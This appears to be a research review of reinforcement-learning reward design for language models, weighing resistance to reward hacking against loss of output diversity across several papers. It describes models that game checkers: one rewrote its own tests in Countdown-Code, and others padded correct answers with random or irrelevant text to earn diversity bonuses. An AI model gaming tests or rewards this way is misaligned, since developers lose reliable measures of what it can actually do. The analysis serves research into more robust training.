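Rule-based correctness rewards are harder to game than most learned graders, but training on them often makes a model's outputs less varied. These two effects may have the same cause. A rule that rewards only a correct final answer leaves a policy little else to exploit, but it also gives no extra reward for keeping a second method once one works. If so, a developer who wants more variety has to reward something besides correctness, which gives the policy something new to game.

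*Physics-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to solve physics problems with images, nearly makes this argument. It compares a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer with a "dense" reward made of five components. The dense reward can rank one correct response above another, but the paper argues that a policy can game this ranking, since good LaTeX formatting earns credit without any physics. It recommends the 0-or-1 reward. The paper focuses on the quality of the training signal, so it supports only the part of the argument about hacking.

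*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) instead attributes both hacking and loss of variety to RLVR optimizing only what a program can score. If this is right, the two problems should often occur together. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, also describes reduced diversity as a consequence of reward hacking. The policy that ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs is an extreme case, since it had lost both accuracy and variety.

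### DeepSeek's claim about exploration

*DeepSeek-R1* seems to contradict the argument. DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. The paper reports that R1-Zero developed "diverse and sophisticated reasoning behaviors". Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

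But this is variety within a single response. A policy that always tries algebra, checks the result and then tries a diagram uses several methods in each response, yet its responses may all look alike. Researchers who report diversity collapse compare responses with one another, so both findings could be true of the same model.

R1-Zero's responses still differed in their final answers. Taking the most common answer from 16 responses raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 77.9 to 86.7 percent, which couldn't happen if it always gave the same answer to each problem. This doesn't show that it used different methods, or that it had learned strategies its base model lacked. A policy can find new methods when its reasoning is unconstrained, but the reward favors a new method only if it succeeds more often than the old ones.

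### Why some rules are hard to game

A simple reward can still be easy to exploit. Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown-Code, a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which the model returns both a solution file and the file that tests it. The reward depends only on whether the solution passes the returned tests. The model learned to rewrite the tests, and its hacking rate stayed above 96 percent at all three KL penalty strengths they tried, including zero.

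In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a better explanation of why answer matching usually resists hacking. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. This kept the false-positive rate fixed while they varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

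Before training, about 13 percent of the accepted responses were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it ended at 16 percent on average, and true accuracy was 84 percent instead of 97 percent. (The ten runs with a shared wrong answer ranged from 2 to 56 percent, so the increase from 13 to 16 is not reliable. The gap between the two conditions is much clearer.)

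The difference arises because the problems share the model's parameters. If a wrong answer earns reward on one problem but not on 63 others, the updates from those 63 make it less likely on all of them. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own parameters. Ordinary answer matching benefits from this sharing because a wrong number that earns reward on one problem usually doesn't on the next. In the earlier experiments, the word "python" earned reward on every problem, so no updates made it less likely.

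A developer therefore gains most by fixing checker errors that the model can trigger on many problems. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### Learned graders can narrow a model more

Training with learned graders can also reduce variety, which is evidence against simple rules being the cause. Chen and colleagues note in their work on overtraining that researchers had seen reinforcement learning from human feedback reduce diversity before RLVR became common. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also describe training for accuracy and helpfulness as reducing a model's range of ideas in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*.

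Damani and colleagues measured the effect in stories. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human-written stories, then trained it to beat human stories in comparisons judged by a language model. This raised its win rate more than any other method they tried but produced the least varied stories. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human stories, and about 30 percent were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other methods' stories.

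A correctness reward gives any two correct responses the same score. A learned grader usually gives them different scores, even if a reader would like both equally, and training then favors the one with the higher score. With the weak KL penalty described earlier, a score difference of 0.1 moves almost all of the probability to one response at the optimum.

The result depends on what the grader learns to recognize. Damani and colleagues also trained a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a response came from a set of demonstrations or from the policy. Their method, VARL, multiplies this estimate by the correctness reward:

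Reward = correctness × estimated probability that the response is a demonstration

The discriminator keeps learning during training, so if the policy starts to overuse one tone or trick, the discriminator can use that habit to identify the policy's responses, and their reward falls. On the story task, VARL raised the win rate from 2 to 22 percent and kept the stories much more varied than training on the judge alone did. On Countdown-Code, it cut hacking to about 1 percent and raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same cheat.

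VARL is the best evidence that one added signal can help with both reward hacking and loss of variety, but the team measured variety in one task and hacking in another. The method also needs demonstrations, and its discriminator can learn the wrong feature. When the discriminator was given whole stories instead of short descriptions of them, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short.

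### Changing the optimizer but not the reward

A correctness reward allows a model to lose variety but doesn't require it to, so whether variety falls depends on how training changes the model. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* by giving two very different optimizers the same kind of reward from an answer checker.

Evolution strategies (ES) don't calculate which tokens to make more likely. They add random noise to all of the model's parameters to create a set of slightly different copies, 32 in this study. Each copy answers training problems and earns an average reward. The update then moves the original parameters toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

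New parameters = old parameters + α × average of (standardized reward × noise)

Here α sets the step size. The researchers compared this with GRPO using eight rollouts per problem, which took about as much computation. They trained the first three models below on GSM8K and the last on harder mathematics. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@32, averaged over six varied benchmarks for the first three models and four mathematics benchmarks for the last.

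| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.0% / 80.2% | 42.9% / 79.9% | 41.5% / 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1% / 78.6% | 47.1% / 77.0% | 45.9% / 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1% / 83.0% | 61.0% / 81.5% | 59.6% / 83.1% |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 1.5 billion | 47.7% / 77.4% | 52.9% / 78.0% | 49.9% / 78.9% |

GRPO produced the higher pass@1 for every model, and ES produced the higher pass@32. In the tracked run, token entropy also fell sharply under GRPO but stayed fairly stable under ES. Both used the same reward, so the difference must come from the optimizer.

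ES may have preserved more variety partly because the models learned less from it. It raised accuracy less than GRPO in all four cases and slightly lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model. A GRPO run that stopped earlier might have given similar results, since much of the loss in pass@k comes late in training. The Llama result is harder to explain this way, because ES achieved 60 percent of GRPO's gain in pass@1 while pass@32 rose by 1.8 points with ES and fell by 1.6 with GRPO. Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy would settle whether ES's smaller accuracy gains explain the difference.

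Ba and colleagues suggest that ES benefits from differences between its copies. If one copy solves a problem 90 percent of the time and another solves it 10 percent of the time, and each tries once, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one succeeds. With two attempts from a single model that solves it 50 percent of the time, the chance is only 75 percent. But ES ends with a single model, and the researchers prove that this model keeps the benefit only under certain conditions.

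The ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far from their original parameters as the GRPO models did. A model can therefore keep the base model's range of solutions without its parameters staying close to the base model's.

The team also split training between the two optimizers. On the DeepSeek model, ES followed by GRPO reached 52.3 percent at pass@1, only slightly below GRPO alone, and 79.2 percent at pass@32, higher than either method alone. On the Llama model, the same sequence did worse than GRPO alone on both measures. None of these experiments used a checker with a known loophole, so they don't show whether ES is more or less prone to hacking.

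### Adding a bonus for variety

The most direct remedy is to reward variety. DIVER, the method Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, scores each rollout by how much it differs from the others in its group. One measure compares the wording, and the other is the share of a rollout's formulas that appear in none of the others.

A policy can score well on either measure without finding a new method. Suppose a response uses four formulas that also appear in other rollouts, so its formula score is 0. Adding four irrelevant formulas that no other rollout uses raises the score to 0.5. Wrong responses make gaming even easier, because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right.

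Hu and colleagues therefore cap the bonus and pay it only on correct answers:

Reward = correctness + λ × correctness × min(diversity score, cap)

They also reduce the weight λ during training, so that the policy explores more at the start. When they gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, the responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

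The cap alone could not have prevented this, because when all eight rollouts are wrong, GRPO scales even a tiny difference in the bonus up to a full-sized advantage, as it does with format rewards. Restricting the bonus to correct answers makes every reward 0 again in a group with no correct answers.

The same scaling affects groups in which every answer is right. If two of eight correct rollouts earn a bonus of 0.1 and the others earn none, their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for the two right and six wrong answers in the first example of GRPO. Training then makes the six correct solutions without a bonus less likely because they are too similar, however low the cap on the bonus is.

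Hu and colleagues also present a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But for a finished response, the bonus in the proof equals the diversity score, so with a large enough λ, an unusual wrong response could earn more than an ordinary correct one. Restricting the bonus to correct answers protects against this better than the proof does.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best version of DIVER averaged 43.1 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 percent for a GRPO variant. Its pass@32 on OlympiadBench was 68.9 percent, 2.1 points higher than the GRPO variant's. At pass@1024, it solved 86.7 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, two more problems than the next best method. Hu and colleagues report that all the trained models beat the base model even at these large values of k, unlike in the studies that found a collapse. The tests therefore show an advantage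 over other trained models, but they don't show that DIVER can reverse a collapse.

A rule-based correctness reward can still be hacked when it is combined with a diversity term. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) tried this combination on GSM8K, and the policy learned to answer correctly and then add random text to make its responses look different from one another. The researchers then multiplied the diversity term by the response's similarity to the question, and the policy switched to irrelevant text that was superficially related to the question. The problem didn't occur with learned reward models, because they score the whole response.

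DIVER could have the same weakness, though Hu and colleagues have some evidence that it does not. A language model that judged relevance and efficiency, among other qualities, ranked DIVER's solutions first in 76.4 percent of cases. Hu and colleagues tested only whether the policy gamed the bonus, and did not use a faulty answer checker.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains for both quality and diversity, adds more safeguards. A response earns diversity credit only if its quality exceeds a threshold that varies by prompt, and it loses reward if it is too long, uses the wrong language or has broken formatting. A policy may learn to get around each of these rules too.

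### Dividing the reward by similarity

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, reduce the reward for responses that resemble others in the group. A small separate model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program uses these lists to measure similarity:

Adjusted reward = reward / (1 + total similarity to the other responses)

A correct response with a total similarity of 4 gets a reward of 1/5, or 0.20, while one with a total of 2 gets 1/3, or about 0.33. When the original rewards are 0 and 1, a wrong response still gets 0, so the formula needs no separate restriction to reward only correct answers. But the total includes similarity to wrong responses, so a correct solution that starts like several failed ones gets a smaller reward. Irrelevant text could also lower the similarity, as it did with the diversity term on GSM8K.

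On a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method raised average accuracy from 54.8 to 56.7 percent with GRPO and from 56.0 to 58.2 percent with Dr. GRPO. These gains rest on few problems; on the AMC23 benchmark, for example, the 5-point gain is two of 40 problems. The paper reports only pass@1, so it doesn't establish that the trained model could solve more problems over many attempts. It also includes no test for hacking.

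### Sharing the update among correct responses

Lochab and colleagues leave the reward alone. Their method, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to a group's correct rollouts but gives more of it to the less likely ones. If n rollouts are correct, rollout i receives this share:

wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/πᵢ) / (sum of 1/π over the correct rollouts)

Here πᵢ is the policy's probability of producing the response. The setting τ controls how strongly the method favors rare responses. At τ = 0, the shares are equal and the method is ordinary GRPO.

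Suppose four of eight rollouts solve the arithmetic problem. Three work from left to right, a method with a probability of 30 percent, and one adds the positive numbers first, which has a probability of 10 percent. For simplicity, the table treats each method as a single response.

| τ | Advantage of each left-to-right rollout | Advantage of the positives-first rollout | Total for each method |
|---|---|---|---|
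| 0 (GRPO) | +1.00 | +1.00 | 3.0 and 1.0 |
| 0.5 | +0.83 | +1.50 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| 1 | +0.67 | +2.00 | 2.0 and 2.0 |

At τ = 1, both methods receive the same total push, so sampling no longer favors the common one. Real responses are much longer, and their probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude. In the formula as written, the least likely correct response would then receive almost all of the share controlled by τ, even if it is unusual only in its wording.

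Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five benchmarks. They also tried pass@k training, which rewards the policy for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. Each cell gives average pass@1 followed by pass@64.

| Model | GRPO | UCPO | Pass@k training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.8% / 74.8% | 39.7% / 78.3% | 35.1% / 77.9% |
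| DeepSeek reasoning model, 7 billion | 47.4% / 79.7% | 47.6% / 83.3% | 42.7% / 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.1% / 68.4% | 33.9% / 73.2% | 28.8% / 71.1% |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. It lowered pass@1 by about 2 points on the smallest model and by almost nothing on the others. Lochab and colleagues highlight the larger DeepSeek model's result on the 2024 AIME, where pass@64 rose from 70 to 80 percent. That gain is three of the 30 problems, and a simpler method that adds an entropy bonus to the advantage also reached 80 percent.

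With GRPO, an average of 18.2% of the expressions in a correct solution didn't appear in the other correct solutions. UCPO raised this share to 21.5%, while ordinary entropy regularization, which rewards uncertainty over all responses, lowered it to 15.4%. This supports the idea that training needs to target variety among correct responses specifically.

UCPO could make reward hacking worse when the checker is faulty, a case Lochab and colleagues didn't test. UCPO's ideal policy gives the same probability to every response the checker accepts, correct or not. If the rare rollout in the example were the fake Python output, accepted because it contains the word "python", UCPO at τ = 0.5 would raise its advantage from +1.00 to +1.50. GRPO tends to neglect rare accepted responses, which can keep a rare exploit from spreading, and UCPO removes that accidental protection.

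### Training for pass@k

Pass@k training gives less weight to problems that the policy is already likely to solve within k attempts, so more of the training signal comes from harder ones. In Lochab and colleagues' experiments, it raised pass@64 slightly but lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points. In Hu and colleagues' runs, however, it averaged 41.5 percent at pass@1, slightly above the GRPO variant's 40.7 percent.

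A policy can do well at this objective with a single method if it works on enough problems. Hu and colleagues found that rollouts differed less in wording and formulas as pass@k training progressed. The objective also does not exclude false positives, since one wrongly accepted response makes a whole set of attempts count as a success. Neither team tested it with a faulty checker.

Chen and colleagues' remedy for overtraining is similar. They estimate how much each problem can still add to pass@k and focus the updates on the problems that can add the most. They report higher average pass@k than standard RLVR across a wide range of k.

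### Entropy over accepted answers

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, reward uncertainty only among responses that the checker accepts. They call this quantity effective entropy:

Effective entropy = −sum of π × ln π over accepted responses

The VEPO method adds a term with a small weight to GRPO's objective. This term gives extra reinforcement only to accepted responses, and gives more to those with lower probability.

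On a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, VEPO raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 58.9 to 61.1 percent and pass@32 from 77.2 to 78.5 percent. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the gains were 2.2 and 1.5 points. Three repeated runs at each size also showed gains on both averages, though the pass@32 results on individual benchmarks were mixed.

Fu and colleagues have some of the best evidence that a remedy preserves variety in methods. They took 441 problems that both the GRPO model and the VEPO model had solved at least eight times, drew eight correct solutions from each model per problem, and grouped the solutions by strategy. They used equal numbers so that the more accurate model wouldn't seem more varied just because it had more correct solutions. The average number of strategies per problem rose from 2.31 with GRPO to 2.68 with VEPO, with a 95 percent confidence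 interval of 0.24 to 0.50 for the increase.

They trained with Math-Verify and tested with a different checker, prime_math, which they consider more rigorous. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from wrong answers that Math-Verify accepts. But this check would not catch padding. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so longer responses are less likely and get a larger push. If each token has an average log-probability of −0.3, a correct response of 2,000 tokens gets about twice the extra push of one with 1,000. A policy could exploit this by writing more than necessary.

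### What remains of the trade-off

These results show that not every reward that resists hacking has to reduce a model's variety. UCPO and ES achieved higher pass@k than GRPO with the same kind of correctness reward. Learned graders don't reliably preserve variety either, and they can reduce it more than rule-based rewards do.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, because rewarding variety can give the policy a new way to hack the reward. To favor variety among correct responses, training needs some way to tell them apart, which a correctness check doesn't provide. The methods above use differences in wording or formulas, resemblance to demonstrations, or the policy's own probabilities. A policy can change all of these without changing how it solves the problem. Restricting the variety bonus to correct answers prevents the worst failures, but it doesn't stop the policy from adding padding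 after a correct answer.

Methods that protect variety among accepted responses also protect wrong responses that the checker accepts, so they need a more precise checker than ordinary GRPO does. How much more precise is unknown, because the DIVER, DRA-GRPO, UCPO and VEPO papers include no training runs against a checker with a planted loophole. The faulty arithmetic checkers of Egashira and colleagues would suit such a test well.

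*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the reward is a reason for variety. Suppose a checker accepts two kinds of response, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being an unnoticed exploit. A policy that uses only one kind has a 10 percent chance of being wrong every time, and splitting responses evenly between the two reduces that chance to 1 percent. Variety therefore lowers the risk of total failure but not the expected share of wrong responses, which is 10 percent in both cases.

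### When variety matters to a user

Pass@1 matters most for someone who asks a question once and reads one answer. In Ba and colleagues' comparison, GRPO had the highest pass@1 for every model, even where it lowered pass@32.

Variety becomes useful when someone can sample many responses and recognize a correct one, for example by running thorough tests on code or checking a formal proof. A weak check can cancel this benefit. If it accepts 2 percent of wrong responses, then on a problem the model can't solve, there is a 48 percent chance that at least one of 32 attempts passes.

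A user who can't check the answers can sample many and take the most common one, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. This works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. A correct solution that appears once in 256 attempts raises pass@256, but majority voting won't select it.

Variety also matters to developers because the policy trains on its own responses. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the more varied groups of rollouts and another on the less varied ones. The first model scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects.

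Users who ask for stories or brainstorming want variety even among a few responses. Correctness rewards don't apply to these tasks, so developers who want variety there have to rely on learned graders or human examples.
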